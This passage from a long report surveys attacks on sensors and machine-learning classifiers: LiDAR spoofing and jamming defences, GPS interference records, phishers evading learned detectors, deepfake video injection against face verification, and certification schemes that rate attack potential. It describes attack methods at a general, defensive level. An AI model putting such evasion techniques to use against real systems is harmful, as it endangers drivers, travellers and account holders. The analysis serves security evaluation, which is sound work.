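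False alarms matter because they switch the car to dead reckoning, which gets less accurate the longer it runs. Nagata and colleagues cite an analysis in which a position error of 0.29 metres can be enough to make a car leave its lane on an ordinary road. At 50 km/h, a half-degree heading error moves the estimated position sideways by about 12 centimetres per second, so the position error reaches 0.29 metres in about 2.4 seconds. Dead reckoning can replace the LiDAR during a short attack, but not for a long drive.

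A slow attack might also stay below the threshold. If the system tolerates a difference of 0.1 metres per second between the two estimates, an attacker who makes the LiDAR estimate drift sideways at that speed needs about three seconds to reach 0.29 metres. The researchers assume the attacker cannot access the vehicle's software, so the attacker may not know the threshold. An attacker who had bought the same model of vehicle could find it out.

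ISD-SLAM needs no extra hardware on vehicles that already have motion sensors. It doesn't assume a limit on the number of false LiDAR points, but it does assume that the attacker leaves the motion sensors alone, which is again an assumption about how many sensors someone can corrupt. Sound can shake the moving parts of an inertial sensor, and Xiao and colleagues conclude that combining sensors cannot completely prevent attacks through unintended physical signals.

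Designers can make such sound easier to detect by digitising the same output at two different rates. The 1,010 hertz vibration that appears as 10 hertz at 1,000 samples per second appears as 110 hertz at 900. A real movement of 10 hertz appears as 10 hertz at both rates, so a disagreement suggests interference. An attacker could choose a frequency that appears as 10 hertz at both rates, such as 9,010 hertz, but the sensor's moving parts respond strongly only near their natural frequency and might hardly react to it. The check requires a second digitiser and assumes that the attacker cannot find a frequency that both shakes the sensor and produces the same false reading at both rates.

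### Recovering echoes from the full waveform

Sensors sometimes discard evidence of an attack before it reaches the computer. For every measurement, a LiDAR receiver records a waveform, the strength of the incoming light over time. The sensor normally finds the strongest peak, converts its arrival time into a distance and discards the rest. When an attacker floods the receiver with pulses, the strongest peak is usually one of the attacker's, and the point cloud becomes random. The genuine echo is weaker but still in the waveform.

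*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) uses these discarded waveforms. Many LiDARs measure in several directions at once. The attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so all the receivers active at that moment register the same false pulses, as on the VLP-32c. Genuine echoes differ because each comes from a different point in the scene.

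Removing every pulse that appears in several waveforms at once left some attack pulses in place and produced many false positives, perhaps because neighbouring beams often hit the same flat surface and return at nearly the same time. The researchers instead trained a neural network, PULSAR-Net, to label each part of a waveform as background, genuine echo or attack pulse. The system deletes the attack pulses and takes the strongest remaining peak.

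Recording attacks in many different traffic scenes was impractical, so the researchers trained the network on waveforms calculated from ordinary point clouds. They randomly varied the timing of the simulated attack pulses by up to 20 nanoseconds so that the network could not rely on regular timing. On simulated attacks, the network recovered at least 82% of the vehicles that the jamming had hidden, at least twice the figure for a simple baseline.

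They then tested it on a full-waveform LiDAR that they had built with a major supplier. The reconstruction rate for hidden vehicles was 92% in stationary scenes and 73% while driving. That is impressive for a network trained only on simulated attacks, and earlier work had found no effective defence against this kind of jamming. Still, the lower rate came from the driving tests, which are closest to the intended use.

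The defence no longer assumes that an attacker cannot drown out the genuine echoes. Instead, it assumes that the attacker cannot send different pulses to receivers that are active at the same time, and that the genuine echo is still distinguishable in the recorded waveform. Yoshida and colleagues consider it impossible to target a single receiver because the beam spreads out. Like the earlier limit of 200 false points, this is a claim about the attacker's optics, but it may hold for longer because the receivers are so close together. The second assumption would fail if the attacker drove a receiver to its maximum output, because the recorded waveform would not preserve the echo.

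The defence's main drawback is the amount of data it must process. A typical scan in the work of Nagata and colleagues has 32 × 1,800 directions and 800 time steps per direction, or about 46 million values, while the point cloud has at most 57,600 points. Ordinary three-dimensional neural networks exceeded the memory of large graphics processors, so the researchers used a design that needed less memory. They also point out that commercial LiDARs usually do not provide access to raw waveforms, so few carmakers could add the defence to their present sensors. The network can also mistake a genuine echo for an attack pulse and delete a real object, so a manufacturer would have to measure the network's errors in normal traffic.

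### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

Each of these checks could act as a run-time monitor for the assumptions of a formal proof. Suppose an engineer has proved that a car will stop before an obstacle, provided that LiDAR distances are wrong by at most half a metre and the brakes respond within a fifth of a second. A monitor can estimate the probability that a condition currently holds, and the car can slow down when that probability becomes too low.

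The car then has to combine the monitors' outputs. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin et al., 2022) addresses this problem. Suppose one monitor gives a probability of 0.95 that the LiDAR condition holds and another gives 0.90 for the brakes. If failures of the two conditions are independent, both hold with probability 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. If the failures may be related, that probability could be as low as 1 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.85, which happens when the two never fail together.

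The difference is small here, but it grows with the number of assumptions. If ten independent conditions each hold with probability 0.95, they all hold together with probability 0.60. Without independence, that probability is only guaranteed to be at least 0.50. A long list of assumptions can make the combined confidence too low to be useful even when each monitor reports fairly high confidence, and the car would then slow down often on ordinary drives.

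Wrongly assuming independence is more dangerous for backup sensors. When the proof needs only one of two sensors to be correct, and each is correct with probability 0.90, independent failures give a 0.99 probability that at least one is correct. An attacker has reason to look for a single source of interference that disturbs both sensors, which could reduce that probability to 0.90.

Any rule for combining probabilities also works only if the individual probabilities are right. When a calibrated monitor gives a probability of 90%, the condition holds 90% of the time. Engineers can check calibration on recorded data, but for attacks the result depends on how many attacks they include in the data.

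For example, suppose a monitor misses 10% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1% of unattacked scans. If half of the calibration scans contain an attack, a scan without an alarm has a 91% chance of being free of attacks. If only one scan in 1,000 contains an attack, that chance is 99.99%, even though the monitor's error rates are the same. To choose between the two figures, a manufacturer would need to know how often people attack the sensors of cars on the road.

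## Recorded attacks and surveys of practice

A manufacturer could use records of real attacks to estimate how often to expect an attack. The records might also show whether attackers keep their changes small, which is the assumption behind a perturbation budget.

### A search for attackers who must stay unnoticed

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attack would work only if people could not tell the altered input from the original. They sorted attackers by action space, the set of inputs an attacker can choose from:

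| Action space | What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | a given input with changes that people cannot detect | none found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | a given input with any changes that keep its content | pirated stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | anything that looks genuine to a person | disguise that gets a banned visitor past cameras and guards |
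| Content-constrained input | anything with the required content or function | spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | anything | fooling the face recognition of a stolen phone |

In the boxing example, someone streams a pay-per-view match to people who have not paid, and a model compares streams with the copyrighted broadcast. The attacker has to keep the match watchable, but the viewers want the attack to succeed and do not mind a cropped picture or a wide border. Pirates already crop the picture and add borders, and some film a television screen. Such changes move or replace most of the pixels, so the perturbation is usually large in every norm. Spammers often have no reference input, because they design their images from scratch.

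Gilmer and colleagues also examined the examples other papers used to justify small budgets, and found an easier attack each time. A driver might subtly alter a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but a person can review the photograph if someone disputes the fine. A clear spray that overexposes the plate works against both the camera and the reviewer. In several scenarios a less noticeable attack would help the attacker, for instance by lasting longer, but a more visible one could still succeed.

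They conclude that the usual rules "currently lack a strong security motivation". They also argue that a defence which causes more errors on ordinary inputs should count as making a system less secure, since an attacker can keep submitting them until the model gets one wrong.

### Whether small-norm robustness is a foundation

Mangal and colleagues replied to such criticism in 2023. They defend the norm-bounded attacker model, but accept that its attacker is too weak because real attackers do not have to stay within ε, and also too strong because changing every input value at will requires complete control of the input.

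One argument is that robustness to norm-bounded changes is the "bedrock" for other kinds of robustness. Researchers can reuse the methods for rotations, for example, and some experiments found that training against norm-bounded changes also helped against other changes. Gilmer and colleagues had reported a case where it did not help. They took the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and altered only the background around each digit. The digits remained easy to read, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, typically needed only six attempts to cause an error. Because robustness in a norm carries over to only some other changes, a designer has to test the ones that matter.

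The other argument is that nobody can define "means the same to a person" precisely enough for a proof. A second neural network could judge whether two images are similar, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, which would make the proof worthless. This argument is right, and it fits Tramèr and colleagues' finding that a perfect similarity measure would amount to a perfect classifier.

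These are good reasons for mathematicians to work with norms, but they only partly answer a criticism about security. Gilmer and colleagues objected that they knew of no attacker who has to keep a change small, and the difficulty of defining similarity is not evidence that one exists. A certificate for 8/255 would not stop a pirate who crops the picture. Security engineers also do not always need to define similarity, because some limits concern access, such as the number of sensors an attacker can reach.

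The reply is stronger as an argument about network quality. Mangal and colleagues point out that a network whose answer depends on a meaningless change has learned to rely on the wrong features. They also acknowledge that companies deploy models without this kind of robustness and that few have adopted certified defences.

### False positions in the air and at sea

Satellite navigation provides some of the best field records of attacks on sensors, because pilots report interference and aviation authorities count the reports. The signals are so weak when they reach the ground that a transmitter there can easily drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing).

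The Latvian air navigation service, LGS, recorded 26 cases of GPS interference in 2022 and 1,276 in 2025, according to bb.lv's *В Латвии сообщили о сотнях GPS-помех в небе* (2026). Mondo's *Mape postaju čista fikcija* (2026) gives figures for Finland, and EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* those of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. A separate workgroup and GPSWise, a private tracking site, count affected flights instead:

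| Source of the count | Period | Number | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGS, Latvia | 2024 | 820 | cases of interference |
| LGS, Latvia | 2025 | 1,276 | cases of interference |
| LGS, Latvia | January to April 2026 | 379 | cases of interference |
| Finland | 2025 | 1,704 | cases of interference |
| Finland | January and February 2026 | 421 | cases of interference |
| ICAO | January 2023 to September 2024 | 36,253 | interference events |
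| Workgroup | one month | 41,000 | spoofed flights (estimate) |
| GPSWise | each day, 2026 | about 900 | affected flights |

ICAO's total averages about 1,700 events a month, while the workgroup estimated 24 times as many spoofed flights in a single month. The two figures do not necessarily conflict, because one event can affect many flights and some crews may not report what they see. Finland's monthly average was about 50% higher in early 2026 than in 2025, while Latvia's count for January to April was 5% lower than a year earlier. These national figures combine jamming with spoofing, so they do not show how often a receiver reported a false position.

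The false positions can be far from the true ones. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) cites a 2026 US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guide that describes aircraft moving miles off their actual path on the cockpit map. An aircraft waiting on the runway may appear to be somewhere else. A shift of one mile is more than 5,000 times the 0.29-metre error that can take a car out of its lane. Much of the interference comes from armed forces trying to stop drones, and airliners happen to be within range. These attackers have no reason to keep the error small enough for a pilot to overlook.

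Aircraft can mostly navigate without GPS by using inertial sensors and ground-based transmitters. The Latvian civil aviation agency says this keeps flights safe. But an aircraft's clocks, weather radar and ground-proximity warnings may all use GPS, so one false signal can disrupt several systems. Some pilots switch off terrain warnings that keep sounding at a safe altitude. Ron Hay, who heads the international federation of airline pilots' associations, fears that crews will stop trusting these warnings. False alarms in a water plant cause a similar but less dangerous problem.

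Investigators have examined one fatal crash that involved interference, that of an Azerbaijan Airlines aircraft in Kazakhstan at Christmas 2024, which killed 38 people. According to Mondo, a report of February 2025 confirmed that the pilots had lost GPS and received terrain warnings while trying to land in fog. Interference was not the primary cause, but it kept them from landing at their planned airport. The crash shows that losing a sensor can contribute to a disaster, but the crew did not follow a false position into the ground.

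*Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that attacks on aviation communications, including spoofing and jamming, have delayed flights and endangered safety at airports. The GAO wants the FAA to do more to prevent them. Ships and aircraft depend on the same navigation satellites, and Hunt dates the problem for both from Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Galileo's message authentication would not end it, because an attacker can still jam or delay the signals.

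### Attacks that leave no record

A pilot can easily notice a reported position that jumps several miles, but may miss one that drifts by a few metres a minute. The records therefore overrepresent large perturbations. They refute the assumption that attackers always stay within a small budget, but they cannot show that nobody makes small changes.

The gap is probably much wider for attacks on neural networks. When a model mislabels an image, the operator may never find out, or may attribute the error to the model's normal failure rate. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), a set of interviews with companies and government bodies, found that 22 of 25 organisations lacked the tools to secure their machine-learning systems, and that most of their security engineers could not detect an attack on such a system. If victims notice and publish one attack in a hundred, the chance that 100 attacks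 leave no public record is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%.

Some attacks come to light when researchers ask about them. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) found evidence in its interviews of semi-automated fraud against machine-learning systems, and *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) presents an estimate of incidents that the media did not cover. The absence of attacks from a database is therefore weak evidence that none have happened.

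### How phishers get past a learned detector

For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and misuse, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They then asked a security company for data from a working detector of phishing sites, which imitate genuine websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector had flagged some 9,000 phishing samples as uncertain and passed them to human experts.

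Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked more closely at a small subset of the rest and found decades-old tricks. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) lists blurring, cropping and misspelling among them. None of these requires computing a gradient, which shows which changes to an input would raise a model's error.

The sample is good evidence that simple tricks work, but it would miss many sophisticated attacks because it contained only pages that the detector could not classify with confidence. An attacker who had computed an effective perturbation could have caused the detector to classify the page as harmless with high confidence, and the page would not have reached the experts. Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

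A much larger collection provides similar evidence. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* examined 451,000 real phishing sites and models that recognise them by their resemblance to well-known brands. Phishers evaded the models by attacking the processing steps around them, imitating harmless logos, or leaving the logo out. Removing the logo changes the picture a lot, but the victim may not care as long as the page still asks for a password. In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, phishers submit content-constrained inputs.

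*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites no confirmed case of an attacker using gradients in a network intrusion. It relies on earlier work for this point, so it adds little independent evidence.

An attacker's skill can matter more than the number of queries, which researchers often use to measure an attacker's effort. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team was the first to submit its solution and the winners were the last. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences. Three gave a cost in dollars, and none of those figures included people's time.

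### How much access outsiders have

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked practitioners what outsiders can do with their systems. Between April and July 2023, 271 people who worked with AI in industry answered at least part of an anonymous questionnaire.

Only 4.1% of them, about 11 people, reported that outsiders could both submit inputs and see the model itself, which is what the strongest attacks assume. Another 34.6% described systems to which outsiders could submit inputs without seeing the model. An attacker can then learn from the system's answers, if there are any, but may need many attempts. The survey compares the number of attempts that practitioners allow with the number that 11 published attacks need:

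| Queries | Practitioners who allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| none | 36.5% | 0 |
| fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| more than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| no answer | 19.1% | – |

Researchers have concentrated on a range of query limits that few companies use. An attack that needs 500 queries fails against most of the systems that limit queries but works against all those without a limit, and Grosse and colleagues note that a company could easily add one. A company can enforce a query limit by counting the requests that reach its server, whereas enforcing a perturbation limit requires a reference input. An attacker may get around the query limit by opening more accounts or by preparing the attack on a similar model. A carmaker cannot count attempts, because anyone who buys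 the car can show its camera any number of altered signs.

The practitioners described their own systems and may not know every way to access them, so exposure could be higher. Most worked for companies in Europe or North America, and only about 9% of the companies were carmakers or their suppliers. The survey also left out people who worked only with systems such as ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to the many products that companies have since built on language models. More importantly for perturbation budgets, the questions were about access, and a company that lets outsiders submit inputs usually lets them submit any input, however far it is from an ordinary one.

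### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), argue that most companies should change the system around a model before they try to make the model robust. They support this with a calculation. An ordinary model has accuracy A, and attackers supply a share p of its inputs. Every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. A robust model gives up z of the accuracy but makes no more errors on attacked inputs than on others. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

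z = A · p.

With A = 95% and p = 1%, z is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. Of 10,000 inputs, attackers supply 100, and the ordinary model gets all of these wrong. It also gets 495 (5%) of the other 9,900 wrong, for a total of 595 errors. A robust model with an accuracy of 94.05% also makes 595 errors.

Few robust image classifiers come this close to the accuracy of ordinary ones. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison, in which a robust model was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

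The result depends heavily on what a successful attack costs. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that it may cost far more than an ordinary error, for example if a fraudster moves a loan out of reach of the courts. If it costs k times as much, the same assumptions give z = kpA/(1 − p + kp). The robust model then needs at least the following accuracy:

| Share of inputs from attackers | Equal costs | Attack costs 10 times as much | Attack costs 100 times as much |
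|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.05% | 86.3% | 47.3% |
| 0.01% | 94.99% | 94.91% | 94.06% |

A bank that expects attacks in 1% of cases (p), each 100 times as costly as an ordinary error (k), should prefer a robust model even if it is wrong more than half the time. The recommendation against robust models therefore depends on p and k, which few companies know. Raff and colleagues rate the likelihood of each kind of attack by their own judgement, but they suggest measuring p by having people carefully check a random sample of predictions. If 3,000 checks turn up no attack, p is very probably below 0.1%, provided the checkers would recognise an attack. But p can rise once attackers learn that a model is easy to fool.

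The calculation also assumes that the robust model withstands every attack, but a real one withstands only those within its budget. Suppose only one attack in ten stays within ε and the other nine succeed. With equal costs and p = 1%, the robust model then has to be 94.90% accurate to break even, so it can lose only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. The field evidence suggests that many attackers exceed any small ε, so the case for a norm-robust model is considerably weaker than the original figure implies.

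Raff and colleagues also reviewed eight attacks that others had described as real or practical. Several were academic demonstrations, and others were weaknesses that someone had reported to the company. In the only crime with a reported loss, fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass the face recognition of a government tax system, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. They needed only a convincing face, so they did not have to stay close to any reference input. Raff and colleagues proposed having people register in person and receive a cryptographic key, so that a forged face would be useless by itself.

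Such a redesign is not always possible. In another of the eight cases, researchers took apart an antivirus program and found text that, when added to malware, made the program treat it as harmless. The company had to give the program to its customers, so it could not keep attackers from studying it. Raff and colleagues consider a robust model one of the few workable remedies. They also recommend that banks, governments and their suppliers, and companies whose models other firms build into products, take robustness seriously from the start.

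A car's sign-recognition network is much like the antivirus program, because an attacker can buy the car and study it. The carmaker also cannot use in-person registration to control what appears on the road. But even a robust network does not protect against someone knocking over a stop sign.

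## Security certification: attacker budgets in time, money and equipment

Laboratories that certify smart cards also have to assume that an attacker can buy the product and study it. They rate the attack potential, meaning the time, skill and equipment an attack requires, rather than limiting how far the attacker may change an input. A laboratory can test a product against such a budget by attacking it with those resources.

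### How evaluators count effort

The usual method comes from the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the handbook for evaluators, assigns points to five factors:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find the weakness and carry out the attack | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) |
| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
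| Knowledge of the product | public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Access to the product | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

The evaluator adds up the points. An attack with fewer than 10 points requires only basic attack potential, while one with 20 to 24 requires high potential. If a manufacturer claims that a product resists attackers with high potential, and the evaluators break it with an attack worth 21 points, the product fails. If their only successful attack is worth 25 points, the product passes and they report the weakness as a residual vulnerability.

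The handbook's example is a terminal that requires a code of at least four different digits. There are 5,026 possible four-digit codes, and the terminal allows 60 guesses an hour, so a layman needs about 42 hours on average. The handbook gives this attack 1 point, although its table would give 1 for the time and 1 for easy access. Both totals are far below 10.

Common Criteria states that its point values are not mathematically proven and may need adjusting for different technologies. For example, 6 points for requiring an expert may not represent the same difficulty for an attacker as 6 points for time.

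### Rating a laser attack on a car's LiDAR

One of the three example methods in ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity engineering standard for road vehicles, uses nearly the same points system as the Common Criteria. It labels totals by how feasible the attack is: up to 13 points is high, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. A "high" rating therefore means that the attack is easy, whereas under the Common Criteria it means that the attack is difficult.

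Suppose an attacker at the roadside uses a laser to add a fake car to the point cloud of a VLP-16. The following ratings are an illustration based on assumed values, not a published assessment, and the ready-made device is hypothetical:

| Factor | First team to do it | Team repeating a published method | Buyer of a ready-made device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | up to six months: 17 | up to a month: 4 | up to a day: 0 |
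| Expertise | expert: 6 | expert: 6 | proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge | public: 0 | public: 0 | public: 0 |
| Access | easy: 1 | easy: 1 | easy: 1 |
| Equipment | bespoke: 7 | specialised: 4 | specialised: 4 |
| Total | 31 | 15 | 8 |
| Feasibility | very low | medium | high |

All three columns describe the same sensor model. The number of false points that lasers could add to its data grew about 600-fold in six years, so a manufacturer could not have relied on the first column for long.

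The total is also sensitive to small differences in the estimates. The vehicle standard has no step between one month and six months. If the second team needs five weeks instead of four, its time score rises from 4 to 17 and its total from 15 to 28, which changes the feasibility from medium to very low. The Common Criteria's finer scale would give 7 points for five weeks, for a total of 18.

Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, examined all three example methods. The simplest considers only where the attacker has to be, and rates every attack that needs physical access as very low. Another uses a formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which the software industry uses to rate weaknesses:

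E = 8.22 · V · C · P · U

V stands for the attacker's position, C for the attack's complexity, P for the privileges it requires and U for whether a user has to do something. For physical access, V is 0.20 and the other three factors multiply to at most 0.556, so E is at most 0.91. Everything up to 1.05 counts as very low, so an open debugging port gets the same rating as a key inside a well-protected chip. A laser beam fits these categories poorly, because the attacker has to be nearby but touches nothing. The simplest rating method rates a laser attack medium if the analyst classifies the access as "adjacent", but very low if the analyst classifies it as "physical".

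The points system can distinguish an easy physical attack from a difficult one, but Breier and Hou show that one attack on a control unit can get any of the four ratings, depending on whether someone has published the method and whether the attacker owns the vehicle. The attack uses an electromagnetic pulse to disturb the unit's start-up check. They propose that manufacturers get no credit for a component's resistance until they have the required evidence, which for some attacks means a test. They developed this rule for attacks on chips, but it would also suit perturbation budgets. A carmaker would get no credit for assuming ε = 8/255 until tests showed that larger perturbations are hard to produce.

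Points can also make published attacks easier to compare. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) reviews 42 papers on camera security, finds that their threat models vary widely, and uses ISO/SAE 21434 to classify the attacks by the same criteria.

### Masks and photographs in front of the camera

Face verification has a more developed testing practice. A bank, for example, compares a new customer's face with the photograph on an identity document. An attacker can hold a picture of someone else up to the camera or wear a mask, which specialists call a presentation attack. The standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes how to test whether a system detects such attacks. iBeta's *PAD Testing* (2022) gives the limits that this testing laboratory applied to detection alone, without checking whether the face matched:

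| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical attacks | photographs, paper masks, videos on a screen | silicone, latex or resin masks, 3D animation |
| Kinds of attack | 6 | 5 |
| Materials per kind | up to $30 | up to $300 |
| Attempts in total | 900 | 750 |
| Successful attacks allowed | 0% | 1% |

The available figures on time limits come from a vendor, Unidata. Its *iBeta Level 3 and the New Standards* reports that testers get about 24 hours of hands-on work at Level 2, spread over two to four days. iBeta has since added a Level 3, which Biometric Update's *iBeta's biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up* describes as a response to sophisticated, targeted attacks. Unidata reports that Level 3 allows up to seven days to prepare each kind of attack and sets no fixed limit on cost.

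The laboratory calculates the error rate separately for each kind of attack:

APCER = attacks accepted as genuine / all attempts with that kind of attack

Suppose a system accepts one kind of silicone mask in three of 150 attempts and rejects all 600 other attempts. Its attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) for that mask is 2%. The average over all 750 attempts is only 0.4%, but an attacker who knew the results would choose that mask.

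If all 150 attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%, at 95% confidence and assuming the attempts are independent. At that rate, an attacker who can try 35 times has an even chance of getting in. The laboratory also has to count how often the system rejects genuine users, since a system that rejects everyone would have an APCER of zero.

Companies sometimes advertise a pass as ISO certification, which does not exist. VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3* says the industry's most repeated mistake is attributing the levels to the standard, when they belong to iBeta's own testing programme. iBeta's 2022 brochure makes that mistake, but it also explains that ISO sets no pass mark and that customers may not call their products ISO-certified. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes alternatives to passwords, used quite different limits at the time, allowing 15%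 of attacks to succeed at its lower level and 7% at its higher one, but it also tested how reliably the system recognised genuine users.

A pass therefore means that a laboratory tried certain kinds of attack within stated limits on materials and time, and almost none worked. The laboratory chooses the attacks, so a manufacturer cannot pick the ones its product handles best. However, a product that passes may still be fooled by a better mask that costs the same $300.

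### Video that bypasses the camera

When people prove their identity online, they use their own phone or computer, and a server checks the pictures it receives. In an injection attack, an attacker who controls the phone replaces the camera's pictures with a prepared video, such as a deepfake of the victim. The video can differ from the real view in every pixel, so a small norm budget does not cover it. A presentation-attack test does not cover it either, because ISO (2023) restricts ISO/IEC 30107-3 to attacks at the capture device. A product may pass at every iBeta level and have no defence against injected video, since the attack needs no mask and the $300 limit on masks therefore does not restrict it.

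Better detection at the camera can encourage injection. In Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, Kévin Carta, who directs a testing laboratory, explains that good systems easily detect a screen held up to the camera, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera. Signed camera data could expose injected images, but an online service usually has to accept ordinary webcams, which don't sign their data.

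The European standards committee CEN published *Biometric data injection attack detection*, a provisional specification for testing defences against injection attacks, in November 2024. It is valid for three years at first, and after two years CEN asks its members whether to turn it into a full European standard. In *Injection attack* (2025), Carta names himself as editor of both this specification and its planned international successor, ISO/IEC 25456.

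ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first working draft of the successor, proposes three levels, which may change before publication:

| Level | Evaluation effort | Kinds of fake recording | Methods of injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | self-assessment, or 2 to 3 person-days | none | none |
| Substantial | 25 person-days | at least 10 | at least 2 |
| High | at least 30 person-days | at least 15 | at least 3 |

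The draft sets no permitted error rate for attacks. If the evaluators can repeat a successful attack, they rate its difficulty. The product fails if the rating is at or below the level of the evaluation. The evaluators also make at least 300 genuine attempts, and the system should reject no more than 15% of them.

The rating gives separate points for discovering an attack and for repeating it. It also depends on how hard it is to get the victim's biometric data and whether a person supervises the check. Suppose an expert spends three weeks developing a deepfake attack from public photographs, using some specialised equipment. This scores 6 points for time, 5 for expertise and 2 for equipment. Someone with moderate skills can then repeat the attack in less than a day with standard equipment, which adds 3 points for time and 2 for expertise. The total of 18 falls in the basic band (10 to 19).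 If a trained operator watches the check remotely, the attack gets another 5 points and moves into the next band, but a product evaluated at the substantial level must still withstand it.

### When a passed product would fail

Under the draft's pass rule, a product evaluated at the substantial level passes even if an attack rated high, at 40 points or more, fooled it during the test. The report then lists that attack as a residual risk. Suppose the attack scored 41 points and someone later publishes a tool that lowers its score by 12. It would then score 29, well below the substantial limit, and the same product would fail. A customer who sees only the word "passed" cannot tell whether this has happened. ISO/IEC notes that an attack's level can change over time, and Common Criteria tells evaluators who reuse a tested component to reconsider known weaknesses if new technology has made them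 much easier to exploit.

A norm certificate does not become outdated in this way, because its proof for perturbations within ε remains valid. Laboratories cannot offer such a worst-case guarantee, because even if 25 person-days produce no successful attack, a more inventive team might still find one in the same time. But the laboratory's budget is stated in time, money and equipment, so others can repeat the test and lower the rating when equipment gets cheaper. Revising ε when lasers get cheaper requires knowing how large a perturbation a laser produces.

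A carmaker could combine the two approaches by certifying its sign-recognition network for perturbations up to 8/255 and then rating the easiest way to feed it a larger one. ISO/SAE 21434 gives the example of rating a threat by its most feasible attack path. Breaking the authentication on the camera cable might score 25 points or more, but putting a bag over the stop sign takes a layman a few minutes and scores about 1 point. The certificate would therefore add almost no protection against an attacker who only wants the car to miss the sign.

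### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It mentions adversarial examples and calls for measures to prevent, detect and respond to them "where appropriate". The Act does not prescribe a norm, a value of ε or a level of attack potential. Article 13 requires the provider to tell users what level of robustness and cybersecurity it has tested. The provider could report tests at ε = 8/255 without showing that attackers stay within that limit.

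These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Even then, Article 15 will mostly not apply directly to face verification or to cars. The Act's list of high-risk biometric systems excludes those that only confirm a person's claimed identity. For vehicles, the Act instead requires the Commission to take the requirements into account in future type-approval rules. Guidance on remote identity checks addresses injected video more directly. ISO/IEC lists documents in which French, German and Spanish security agencies and the EU's cybersecurity agency recognise such attacks as feasible.

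To get type approval under UN Regulation No. 155, carmakers must have a cybersecurity management system and assess the risks to the whole vehicle. According to Breier and Hou, the threats they must consider include extraction of cryptographic keys and manipulation of electronic hardware. ISO/SAE 21434, the engineering framework, does not prescribe how to rate the feasibility of an attack. But if a manufacturer accepts a risk because of an assumption, it has to record its reasoning as a "cybersecurity claim", which it can then monitor. An assumed ε could be such a claim, in which case the carmaker would have to write the assumption down but not prove that attackers respect it.
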